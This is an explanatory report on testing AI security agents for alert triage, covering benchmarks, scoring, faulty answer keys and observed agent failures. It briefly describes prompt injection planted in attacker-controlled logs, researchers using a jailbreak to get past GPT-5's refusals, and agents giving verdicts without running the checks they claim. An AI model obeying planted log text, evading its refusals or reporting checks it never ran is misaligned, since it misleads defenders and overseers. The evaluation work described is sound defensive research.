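# Testing AI security agents before deployment: conflicting data, manipulated logs and alert surges

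## What is an agentic security system, and what is a test of one meant to find out?

An agentic security system, or security agent, is a program in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) investigates possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The model chooses which searches to run and which tools to call, reads the results, and then gives a verdict or takes an action. Security agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. They usually investigate alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. Large SOCs receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of which turn out to be harmless. A test of a security agent is meant to find out, before anyone relies on it, how many real attacks it would miss, how much work it would leave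 to people, and how accurate its verdicts would be when the data is contradictory, false or too plentiful.

### The path of one alert

Suppose an outsider probes a company's website for hidden pages, using software that requests hundreds of addresses. Most of the pages do not exist, and the web server logs an error for each missing page. Those log entries are telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, such as logs, network flows and measurements. Copies go to the SIEM (security information and event management), the database where telemetry is collected, searched and turned into alerts. A rule in the SIEM raises an alert when the number of errors from a single source passes a set limit. The SIEM also receives alerts from endpoint detection software on laptops and servers, and from sensors that inspect network traffic.

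Probing of this sort accounts for 126 of the 225 attack alerts in the ALERT-BENCH benchmark. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built the benchmark by replaying four days of recorded company telemetry through a working SIEM (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026).

The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, which is whether to dismiss it (close it as harmless, usually with no further review) or escalate it (pass it to a human analyst for deeper investigation). Most SOCs divide the work into tiers. In the arrangement Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, tier 1 does triage, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attacks that raised no alert. The tier-1 analyst has to find out whether the probing came from a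 stranger or from, say, the company's own vulnerability scanner. If it came from the scanner, the rule worked correctly but the activity was legitimate. Tsegai and colleagues call this a benign trigger, and only a check of the local context can clear it. If the source is a stranger, tier 2 confirms the attack and the SOC responds by blocking the address, cutting the server off from the network and resetting passwords.

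SOCs automated parts of this path long before language models. Platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) run playbooks, which are scripts of the form "if the alert is of this type, look up that record, then do this". Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, note that such fixed rules often fail to adapt to new patterns of attack. Statistical filters can weigh a good deal of context, but only the kinds their designers chose in advance. Unlike a security agent, they can't fetch more evidence when they have too little to decide. The agent takes over triage from the playbook or the tier-1 analyst, and some organisations also let it carry out the response.

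### The agent's loop

The agent reads the alert, chooses a search, reads the result, and either searches again or decides. In ALERT-BENCH it starts with only the alert record. It can retrieve other alerts by rule, machine and time window; search the security records for a user name or network address; count alerts over a period; look for spikes and rare combinations; and look up which machine an identifier belongs to. For the probing alert, a sensible agent might search for the source address in the hour around the alert, find password attempts from the same address on a mail server, check what that server is, and escalate with a short written justification.

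No script fixes how long an agent investigates. Tsegai and colleagues allowed one design up to three tool calls in a single pass, and another, in which each result guides the next search, up to five. Within those limits, the agent stopped when it judged the evidence sufficient. Two agents can therefore receive the same alert, have the same tools and reach a verdict on different evidence. A test that records only the verdict cannot distinguish an agent that looked in the right place and found nothing from one that looked in the wrong place. Looking in the wrong place matters in practice, because agents using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 since overtaken by much stronger models, often dismissed attacks after searches that returned no records.

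Instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, an agent may abstain, which means handing the case to a human without a verdict. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system of the same name, built with the security vendor Fluency Security, that sorts alerts into "actionable" and four kinds of non-actionable. One of the four is "Undetermined", for cases with insufficient evidence. Unless the SOC arranges for someone to read these alerts, marking one "Undetermined" has the same effect as dismissing it, so it is worth checking where an agent's abstentions go.

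### Advising, closing and acting

How much harm a mistake does depends on what the agent may do with its verdict. Mohsin and colleagues rank SOC automation from 0 to 4 by how much human approval remains. At level 1, software scores alerts and an analyst decides. At level 2, it prepares to isolate an infected machine and waits for confirmation. At level 3, it deletes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines on its own while analysts supervise. At level 4, people do little besides audits and policy. None of the examples for the five levels involves simply closing an alert, the authority that vendors of triage agents most often have in mind. For testing, it helps to classify authority by whether the agent can change an analyst's opinion, the state of an alert, or the state of a computer system.

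An agent that only advises can waste an analyst's time or mislead the analyst, but a person still decides whether to act on its advice. How much protection this gives depends on how well the person checks that advice. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) identifies the analyst who trusts a bad tool as the biggest AI risk in a SOC. If analysts accept every recommendation, an advisory agent is in effect closing alerts.

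An agent with authority to close alerts can do much more harm by wrongly dismissing an alert than by wrongly escalating one. A wrong escalation takes a few minutes of someone's time, but a wrong dismissal leaves an attacker at work and files the alert that might have exposed the intrusion as harmless. Many alerts, however, get no human attention today. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. The survey was by Dropzone AI, which sells such agents and so has an interest in that number. Even so, an imperfect agent that reads every alert may catch attacks that a SOC now misses in its backlog. A tester therefore has to measure how the SOC handles alerts now and compare the agent with that.

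An agent that can change systems can do a different sort of harm. If it isolates the wrong server, it can stop a hospital's bookings or a shop's payments within seconds, with no attacker involved. People notice this error at once, but too late to prevent it. An agent may identify the attack correctly and still isolate the wrong machine. A test of such an agent has to measure both how ready it is to act and how often its action is right. *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) describes OpenSec, an environment that measures the two separately.

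How much of this authority organisations have handed over by late 2026 is uncertain. The best figures from outside the vendors come from Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, although sponsors support that report. Of 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow, and the question covered AI of any kind. Figures for agents alone come by way of vendors and vary enormously:

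- The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint found 25% of security teams actively using agentic AI and another 20% running closed pilots, according to Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Some of these agents only retrieve information or rank alerts, while others block addresses.
- Dropzone AI's survey, in Kelly's account, put the use of AI for autonomous investigations at 39%.
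- The research firm Gartner, as relayed by Dropzone AI, estimated the market penetration of stand-alone SOC agents at between 1% and 5%.

Much of the difference between the surveys' figures probably comes from what each survey counted as an agent. Most SOCs now use some AI, and a minority let it run investigations.

### Why a wrong dismissal is hard to notice

An analyst reads every escalated alert, so they can correct wrong escalations, and these leave a record. A wrong dismissal produces no event, so the SOC learns of it only if the attacker sets off another alert, a user complains, a threat hunter happens to find traces, or the damage becomes obvious. In Crowley's survey, the most common triggers for a SOC's response were endpoint alerts (86%) and automated SIEM alerts (78%), followed by user reports (77%) and proactive hunting (63%). A triage agent filters the first two, and an agent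 that misjudges one alert from an intrusion may well misjudge the next for the same reason.

Ordinary performance reports will not reveal the problem either. The number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC metric for ten years, and 70% of Crowley's respondents use it. If an agent starts dismissing real attacks, that number falls and the month looks quiet. Average speed is also misleading, because hasty dismissals improve it. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach, in which attackers hid malware in a trusted business phone program, to argue that fast verdicts need stronger evidence before agents close alerts.

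### The scoring measures, and one worked example

To score an agent, the tester compares its verdicts with an answer key of correct verdicts. For example, a test might contain 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are attacks. Agent A dismisses every alert, while Agent B catches 45 of the 50 attacks and wrongly escalates 500 harmless alerts.

| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all alerts | 99.5% | 94.95% |
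| Miss rate | attacks dismissed ÷ all attacks | 100% | 10% |
| Recall | attacks escalated ÷ all attacks | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | attacks escalated ÷ all escalated alerts | undefined | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate | harmless alerts escalated ÷ all harmless alerts | 0% | 5.0% |
| Investigation load | escalated alerts ÷ all alerts | 0% | 5.45% |
| Negative predictive value | harmless alerts dismissed ÷ all dismissed alerts | 99.5% | 99.95% |
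| F1 | 2 × attacks escalated ÷ (2 × attacks escalated + wrong verdicts) | 0 | 0.15 |

The useless agent has the highest accuracy because attacks are so rare that it gets 9,950 of the 10,000 alerts right by doing nothing. But its miss rate (also called the false-negative rate) is 100%. Investigation load is the share of all alerts that an agent sends to humans. Tsegai and colleagues warn that an agent can bring this to zero by dismissing everything, so investigation load and miss rate need to be read together. Agent B misses one attack in ten and sends people 545 alerts instead of 10,000.

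Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless, so it measures how far a SOC can rely on a closed alert. It is near 100% for both agents, and the difference is easier to see in the share of dismissals that hide an attack, which is one in 200 for Agent A and about one in 1,900 for Agent B. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score between 0 and 1, and researchers like it because harmless dismissals cannot inflate it. But it gives a missed attack and a wasted escalation equal weight, which no SOC would do. When an agent abstains, the case goes to a human and should count toward the investigation load.

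Some of these numbers change with the share of attacks in the test, even if the agent stays the same. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The share is fifty times higher in the worked example, and in ALERT-BENCH it is 18% (225 attacks in 1,247 alerts). If Agent B had the same recall and false-positive rate in all three settings, its precision would be about 80% on ALERT-BENCH and 8.3% in the worked example, while in the large SOC only about one escalation in 560 would be a real attack. A benchmark's precision figure therefore has to be recalculated for the local rate of attacks before it can be used to estimate what share of an analyst's escalations will be real. The miss rate carries over better, provided the attacks are of similar kinds.

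The example also shows why agents should be tested before deployment, when a tester with an answer key knows from the start where all 50 attacks are. Once Agent B is live, its 5 missed attacks are among 9,455 dismissed alerts. A supervisor who rereads 100 of those alerts at random has about a 5% chance of finding any of the missed attacks. A 95% chance would require rereading about 4,260 alerts, nearly half of those dismissed, and the agent would then save much less labour.

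### Five things a test should reveal

Measuring miss rate and investigation load on clean data is only the first step in a test. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 on the use of AI to screen alerts, and found persistent gaps in validation under real operating conditions and in robustness against adversaries. A live SOC faces both difficult operating conditions and adversaries, so a test has to include them deliberately.

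The first is contradiction. Endpoint software may report that a server is clean while a network sensor shows the same server sending data to an unknown address. The tester needs to know whether the agent notices the conflict and searches further, abstains, or settles on one account without mentioning the other. A related problem is over-trust, where the agent relies on one source, such as a reputation feed or the SIEM's own severity score, more than that source's record justifies. An agent that does this can still perform very well while the source is right.

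Resistance to manipulation matters because attackers write part of the evidence. The outsider probing the website chooses the text of every request, the server stores that text in its log, and the agent later reads the log. The text may be a prompt injection, which is text placed in data to make a model that reads it treat it as an instruction or as authority. Attackers can also forge or delete records. The follow rate, which measures this resistance, is the share of corrupted cases in which the agent adopts the planted false label.

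Surges test how well the agent works under load. A real attack, a faulty rule or a deliberate flood may generate alerts faster than the agent can investigate them. An agent that reaches sound verdicts at a hundred alerts an hour may deliver them late or base them on less evidence at ten thousand.

Last, a test should show how closely the agent agrees with human analysts on the same alerts. Testers usually measure this in shadow mode, where the agent runs on live alerts while humans still make every decision. Analysts make mistakes too, so someone has to review each disagreement before counting it against either side.

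## How is a realistic test built, and who decides the right answer?

A test of a security agent needs alerts or incidents, evidence for the agent to search, and an answer key. The evidence can be a store of old logs, recorded telemetry replayed through a working SIEM, or the traces of attacks staged in a copy of a network. In shadow mode, the evidence is the SOC's own live data. The more closely the evidence resembles a working SOC's data, the harder it usually is to be sure of the right answer.

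### Four settings for a test

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions over stored logs | Whether the agent can find records and connect them | How often it dismisses a real attack, if every question concerns a known attack |
| Recorded telemetry replayed through a SIEM | Which searches the agent chooses, and its miss rate and investigation load on a fixed set of alerts | What its response actions would do |
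| Simulated attacks in a copy of the network | How it handles new attacks, and what happens when it blocks an address or isolates a machine | How it copes with the habits and exceptions of the real organisation |
| Shadow mode | How it performs on the organisation's own alerts, faulty data included | A precise miss rate, or the harm its actions would do |

ALERT-BENCH belongs in the second row. Every agent gets the same alerts, but the attack is recorded, so it would continue unchanged even if an agent isolated a machine.

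Testing an agent in a copy of the network shows the consequences of its actions, such as isolating a machine. SimSpace's *Putting AI Agents Through Live Adversary Simulation* recommends copying the real defences, identity systems and user traffic, because a simplified environment hides an agent's mistakes. Pilots follow on an isolated part of the network or with a small group of users, and expand only when the agent passes set thresholds. SimSpace sells such replicas, so it has an interest in recommending them. Even a good replica will probably lack the forgotten scripts and odd working hours that cause many false alarms in a real company.

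Shadow mode includes all of that, but few attacks. At the 0.01% rate one large SOC measured, 20,000 alerts a day would yield about 60 attack alerts in a month, many of them from the same few intrusions. If the agent missed 6 of the 60, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, even if all 60 were independent. The SOC would know about those six only if its analysts had caught them. Staging some attacks during the trial gives the tester more cases with known answers.

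### Questions with one right answer

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* around Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate security products on its Azure cloud. They staged eight attacks modelled on real ones, including a ransomware campaign and an email fraud, and collected 57 tables of logs covering sign-ins, emails, running programs and network traffic. For each attack, they drew an investigation graph that links every alert to the users, machines, addresses and other entities that appear in it. An analyst follows the graph from an alert to a user, from that user to another alert, and so on.

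Each question starts from two alerts on the same graph. A language model wrote the question, which gives the first alert and some of its entities as background. The answer is an entity attached to the second alert, and the agent has to find the connection by querying the database. In one case, the shortest route is to look up a user's identifier and use it to find the account's security identifier. An agent running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, went through two email logs first and still found the answer. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

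A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains a finding from the route: 0.4 for the finding just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. With up to 25 turns per question, GPT-4o averaged 0.293. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, averaged 0.606, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Stronger models have since appeared. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't the share of questions answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.5's average ranged from 0.825 on the email fraud to 0.491 on an intrusion that began with phishing and spread by hand through the company's systems.

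These scores measure the skill of a tier-2 analyst, who already knows that something is wrong. Every question starts from the premise that there was an attack, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a miss rate or an investigation load.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests both investigation and triage with a benchmark called SIABench. Each task comes with captured artefacts such as network recordings, memory dumps, malicious documents and phishing emails, and the agent works on a Linux machine where it can install and run forensic tools. The investigation part has 25 incidents and 229 questions, which the team took from training sites for junior analysts and reworded because the originals often gave away part of the answer. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" reveals that there was a port scan, so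 the team first asks whether there is evidence of one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 81.7% correct answers per incident but answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5, from August 2025, averaged 80.7% and answered every question correctly in 5. An incident has nine questions on average, so an agent that gets four out of five right will rarely finish one without a mistake. Later questions also depend on earlier ones, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network recording can't answer anything about its contents.

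Solutions to the training exercises are public and may be in a model's training data. To reduce this risk, Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, removed company names and gave the files neutral names. They also tried four newer exercises, published after GPT-5's training data ended, and GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, which is reassuring, although the sample is small. GPT-5 sometimes returned policy-violation errors, so the team used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. This makes the GPT-5 results harder to apply to a real SOC, where the model might decline some of the work without a jailbreak.

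For the triage part, the team ran two standard intrusion detectors over recorded traffic and collected 135 alerts, of which 55 were attacks and 80 were false alarms. GPT-5 judged 132 correctly. It missed three attacks and escalated no false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, judged 93 correctly and treated many harmless alerts as attacks. Each alert came with about 10,000 packets of relevant traffic. Tsegai and colleagues point out that an agent tested this way never has to find the relevant evidence among everything else a SIEM holds. The triage scores therefore measure how well a model interprets the right evidence when it is supplied.

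### Credit only for new evidence

An agent can also reach the right verdict without investigating. If nearly all the stolen-password alerts in a test come from real attacks, an agent can escalate every one and repeat the alert's text as its reason. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this alert parroting in *SIR-Bench* and designed their scoring to expose it.

Researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, took 129 incident patterns from the company's security response records. For each pattern, a program built a cloud account like the one in the original incident, with servers, storage and user roles, then attacked it from another account. A typical attack started with leaked access keys, used them to take on roles in other accounts, then listed the stored files and copied data out. The activity left traces in CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions within an account. A language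 model then varied the names, regions, timing and techniques, and engineers rejected about 15% of the variations because they were unrealistic or left too little evidence. The result was 794 cases: 475 attacks and 319 harmless events that look like attacks, such as legitimate administrative work.

Besides the verdict, each case has a list of findings that a thorough investigation should report. A finding counts as novel only if it is absent from the alert, is independent evidence for or against an attack, and requires a search to find. An agent that only repeats the alert could get every verdict right and still score zero on novel findings.

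The team tested only its own agent and does not identify the underlying model beyond calling it a frontier language model. The agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. It reported an average of 5.67 novel findings per attack case, or 41.9% of those expected. It called every expected tool in every investigation, so it would have received full marks on a test that checked only which tools it used, despite reporting less than half of the expected novel findings.

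Some of these totals disagree with the paper's figures for the four attack categories. Weighted by number of cases, the category figures imply that the agent reported about 34% of the expected novel findings and wrongly escalated about 100 harmless cases, compared with 85 in the total. The paper also reports five or more novel findings in 68.4% of attack cases, which is impossible if the highest rate in any category was 61.2%. The miss rate matches the category figures, so it is safer to quote.

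The choice of telemetry also limits how well an agent can score. In cases where someone ran a malicious file on a server, the agent reported only 18% of the expected novel findings and dismissed fewer than half of the harmless cases. CloudTrail doesn't record what programs do inside a server, so much of the evidence an analyst would want was missing. The same agent might do much better with endpoint data.

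### Where the answer key comes from

When testers stage an attack, they know from their script what they did and when, but they still have to work out which alerts the attack caused. ALERT-BENCH treats any alert that matches no annotated attack event as harmless. If the annotations leave out a step of the attack, the benchmark counts a correct escalation of the resulting alert as a false alarm.

Experts can judge what a record means, which a script can't, but they sometimes disagree. For SIR-Bench, five engineers with three to eight years' experience labelled the cases, and a second engineer reviewed each one. The two engineers agreed on 94.2% of verdicts. Their lists of expected novel findings overlapped by 81.3% on average, measured as the number of findings on both lists divided by the number on either. An agent that scores 95% against one engineer's verdicts agrees with that engineer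 about as often as a colleague would, and the test can't reliably rank agents above that level.

The easiest way to get an answer key is to use past analyst decisions, because every SOC has thousands of them. But those decisions include the analysts' mistakes, such as any attacks they dismissed that nobody has since discovered.

Testers also have to decide whether the agent's wording matches the answer key, and they often give that job to another language model. Wu and colleagues first compared text strings, but this method marked agents wrong for writing "The final answer is" before a correct address. They switched to GPT-4o as the judge and checked 163 of its gradings by hand. The agent had submitted an answer in 132 of these, and GPT-4o graded all of them correctly by the team's standards. With a sample of that size, the judge could still be wrong about 2% of the time. The standards were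 lenient. An agent that named two accounts, one of them right, got full credit because security experts thought that narrowing the answer down to two would still help an analyst. A test of an agent that can disable accounts would need a stricter rule.

Judging is easy when the answer is a single name or address. Begimher and colleagues had to match findings in long reports. In early trials they used a model to do the matching, but human annotators often disagreed with its decisions. They switched to a simple measure of shared word order, which agreed with people 91.3% of the time. Such a measure can wrongly match opposite statements, since "The attacker created a new user" and "The attacker never created a new user" have almost the same words in the same order. They still used a model to check separately whether the evidence supported the verdict. That model defaults to finding no attack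 unless the agent has produced concrete evidence of one.

### The labelling errors in CIC-IDS2017

The best-documented example of a faulty answer key is CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The institute staged attacks on a test network over five days. A program grouped the packets into about 2.8 million flows, each meant to represent one connection. If a flow ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during an attack, the institute labeled it as that attack.

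In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the flows themselves and found that many labelled as attacks contained no attack. Most of those labelled as cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) carried no data from the attacker. After correction, the number of flows labelled as cross-site scripting fell from 652 to 27. The number labelled as traffic between infected machines and their controller fell from 1,956 to 738, because the controller had refused about two out of three connections.

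The program that built the flows also wrongly treated a connection as over once one side signalled that it had finished sending, even if the other side was still active. The leftover packets became separate, meaningless flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset and inherited the original connection's label. The fault sometimes reversed the recorded direction of later traffic, so real attack flows got a harmless label. In all, the team rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic.

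Overall accuracy did not reveal the errors in the original data. A standard machine-learning classifier scored 0.99 on both the original and the corrected data, because harmless traffic dominates both. However, its F1 score for the infected machines rose from 0.60 on the original data to 0.99 on the corrected data. On the original data, it had been recognising failed connections instead of the malicious traffic.

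Other researchers found further problems. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports that some attacks were labelled incorrectly, and Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, list doubtful labels as one of five classes of defect. Several repaired versions exist, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes that the dataset is still one of the most used of its kind. That study starts from a corrected release and removes the flows whose labels still conflict.

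The errors matter for security agents because 35 of SIABench's 135 triage alerts take their answers from CIC-IDS2017. Jajodia and colleagues cite the dataset's original release and used its published attack times to separate attack traffic from harmless traffic, but Engelen and colleagues had found those times to be imprecise. Only five of the 35 alerts are attacks, so one wrong label among the five would shift a model's miss rate on them by 20 percentage points. All four models in the triage test got exactly four of the five right. This may be a coincidence, but if they all missed the same alert, its label would be worth checking.

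### Tests that miss their target

Even with a correct answer key, a test can measure something other than the agent. AiSOC, an open-source project that includes a security agent, publishes a set of automatic tests with scores such as 97.0% and 1.000. AiSOC's *Public Eval Harness* explains that these tests do not run the live agent, and that three of the four metrics only check whether parts of the software are consistent with one another. The tests cover 200 invented incidents and finish in about 35 milliseconds without calling a language model.

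| Metric | Score | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the attacker's tactic | 97.0% | Looks for keywords in descriptions written to contain them |
| Completeness of the investigation | 94.2% | Copies the description into a report, then searches the report for words from the description |
| Quality of the response plan | 1.000 | Generates a plan with the required terms already in it, then checks for those terms |
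| Reduction in alerts | 75.3% | Groups 1,000 alerts using a re-implementation of the product's rules |

Only the last of these is a real measurement, and it tests the grouping rules without an agent. The tests are still useful because a programmer who accidentally breaks a report template will see the score drop. The developers say nobody should compare these numbers with a vendor's accuracy figures. They plan a weekly run of the live agent to measure its speed and cost, and they leave those results blank until then. If a score is quoted without its explanation, a buyer may take "97.0% accuracy" for the agent's accuracy. Tests that replace the model with a scripted stand-in carry a similar risk.

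A quick way to check a test is to run it on an agent that dismisses every alert. If the score stays the same, the test isn't measuring the agent. It also helps to compare agents with a simple rule. In ALERT-BENCH, two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated only those two rules' alerts would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. An agent could therefore score very well by learning which rule names to trust, which might be useless in another SOC.

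The number of cases can also be misleading, since many are variations on one another. SIR-Bench's 794 cases come from 129 patterns, AiSOC's 200 come from 55 templates, and ExCyTIn-Bench's 589 test questions come from only eight attacks. An agent tends to pass or fail variations of the same incident together, so counting each one separately makes a result look more certain than it is. For this reason, AiSOC's developers also report an average in which each template counts once.

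### Paired testing

Many questions about security agents concern the effect of a change, such as a contradictory record, a forged log entry or a sudden flood of alerts. In a paired test, the agent handles each case twice, once clean and once with the change, and everything else stays the same. Hard cases are then equally hard in both versions, and the tester can see which verdicts changed.

Suppose an agent gets 200 attack alerts and misses 20. The tester adds a forged entry to the logs and runs the same alerts again, and the agent misses 32. It now misses 18 alerts it had caught before and catches 6 it had missed. If the forged entry had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Tsegai and colleagues used to compare agent designs on the same alerts. If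 the tester instead treated the two runs as separate samples of 200, the probability would be about 7%, and the tester might conclude that the entry had no effect.

Wu and colleagues ran this kind of comparison by varying the evidence available to GPT-4o. The agent averaged 0.213 with raw logs alone, 0.260 with both raw logs and alert tables, and 0.459 with alert tables alone. Adding raw logs to the alert tables clearly lowered the agent's score. But the questions came from the alert tables, so the result doesn't mean that a SOC should hide raw logs from its agent.

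Changing only one thing between versions of a test takes some care, because a forged entry also makes the evidence longer and may push other records out of the search results. A third version, with an ordinary entry of the same length in the same place, shows whether the content of the forgery was responsible for any change in the result. The agent's set-up also has to stay fixed. When Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the questions about an incident at once instead of one at a time, its score on network recordings fell from 88.4% to 74.7%.

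Verdicts also vary by chance. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, three times on each task. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The results still varied, more so for GPT-4o, especially on the harder tasks. One wrong command early in an investigation can change everything after it. Begimher and colleagues averaged ten runs of their agent and found standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points, so a two-point difference between single runs of two agents may be due to chance.

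The clean version therefore needs repeating as much as the altered one. If 20 of the 200 verdicts change between two clean runs, 24 changes after a forgery is not an unusual number, and it would suggest an effect only if far more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other. Repeats also reveal alerts that the agent catches in, say, seven runs out of ten, which a single run would show only as caught or missed. However, repeats can't make up for a shortage of cases. Running five attack alerts ten times each measures how consistent the agent is on those five, but the estimate of its miss rate is still based on five attacks.

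## What do agents get wrong when nobody is interfering?

Before testing an agent on forged logs or alert floods, a tester needs to know how often it errs on clean data. ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai et al., October 2026) measures this baseline in the most detail. Every standard agent design it tested dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, even though nobody had tampered with the logs or flooded the queue.

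### The replay and the five agents

The telemetry comes from a collection that the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) recorded during staged attacks on test networks. Tsegai and colleagues chose one of its eight scenarios, a four-day intrusion, because it raised the fewest alerts and they wanted to run many agents on it. They fed the logs in time order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts using its own rules. The logs kept their original timestamps and machine names, so an agent could search for what else had happened around an alert.

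The team sampled 1,247 alerts. Of the 1,022 harmless ones, 433 were successful logins to a mail server, and most of the rest were routine encrypted connections or generic warnings from a network sensor. The 225 attack alerts came from probing for hidden web pages (126), scanning for weaknesses in the WordPress publishing software (94), scanning for network services (3) and gaining administrator rights on a machine (2).

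Five agent designs investigated every alert. All used GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and the same search tools, and they differed only in how they organised the work. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches in one pass, then decides | 91 | 40.4% | 1 | 10.8% |
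| ReAct | Reasons, searches, reads the result and repeats | 116 | 51.6% | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 | 51.1% | 65 | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, and revises | 158 | 70.2% | 69 | 10.9% |

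Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best and used 5,075 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments models read and write). CoVe did worst and used 33,438. Self-Consistency used 28,002 and missed 31 more attacks than Direct-Prompt.

These agents kept investigation loads low mainly by dismissing attacks. An agent with no errors would have escalated all 225 attack alerts, or 18.0% of the total.

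Most of the missed attacks could have been detected with the available tools. At least one of the five agents caught the attack in 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but all five caught it in only 32. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any agent did would have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts, but it would also have had 143 false alarms and needed five investigations per alert.

### Empty searches

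The agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, though it shows only that nothing matched that search's terms and time window. ReAct dismissed 69 of the 70 attack alerts (98.6%) for which none of its searches returned a record, compared with 47 of the 155 (30.3%) for which at least one search did.

This accounts for the whole difference between ReAct and Direct-Prompt. Direct-Prompt also missed 47 attacks after finding some records, but it found no records for only 55 attack alerts and dismissed 44 of those. ReAct ran more searches, so it had more chances to find nothing, and each empty result made it less likely to escalate. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search was empty and 11.9% when two were.

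Most alerts are harmless, so this habit of dismissing alerts when searches find no records usually leads to the right verdict. Across the five designs, agents that had found no records correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attack alerts. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals and 18.0% of the whole test, so an alert dismissed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. When a search had returned something, attacks made up about 9% of dismissals.

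Some of this may be because the alerts that yield no records are harder in other ways, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. Empty searches also account for only some of the missed attacks. In 391 of the 602 misses across the five designs, the agent had found at least one record. Still, testers can easily check for empty searches in the agent's search history, and the failure matters for security because an attacker can cause an empty result on purpose by deleting logs.

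### Self-review

In ALERT-BENCH, asking agents to check their own work to catch hasty verdicts made the verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, of which 16 had been wrong and became right, while 79 had been right and became wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

Self-Refine and CoVe would both have done better if they had stopped before the review. Self-Refine's main problem was false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, though it also caught six fewer attacks. CoVe's false alarms rose from about 16 to 69, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

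The likely reason is that the review added little information. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine retrieved no new record. It reread the same evidence alongside its earlier reasoning and produced a different interpretation. The result counts against review done in the same conversation and usually without new evidence, but it doesn't show that a second opinion is useless.

### Dismissals on thin evidence

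A wrong dismissal does more harm than a wrong escalation, so it would make sense for an agent to investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert. None of the five designs required this, and none did it consistently. The average number of searches before a dismissal was 0.86 to 1.25 times the number before an escalation.

Four of the five designs gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, measured by the number of searches that returned records. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating, while CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. The fifth design, Direct-Prompt, showed no difference.

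An agent can also give a verdict without running the necessary check. Elastic, which sells a SIEM with a built-in agent, describes models that called a file clean or malicious without looking it up in VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. In its own tests, Elastic gives such an answer at most 6 out of 10, even if the verdict is right.

### AIDA, step by step

Tsegai and colleagues designed a new agent, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to address these failures. It divides the work among one ordinary program and three roles, each filled by a separate instance of the same language model.

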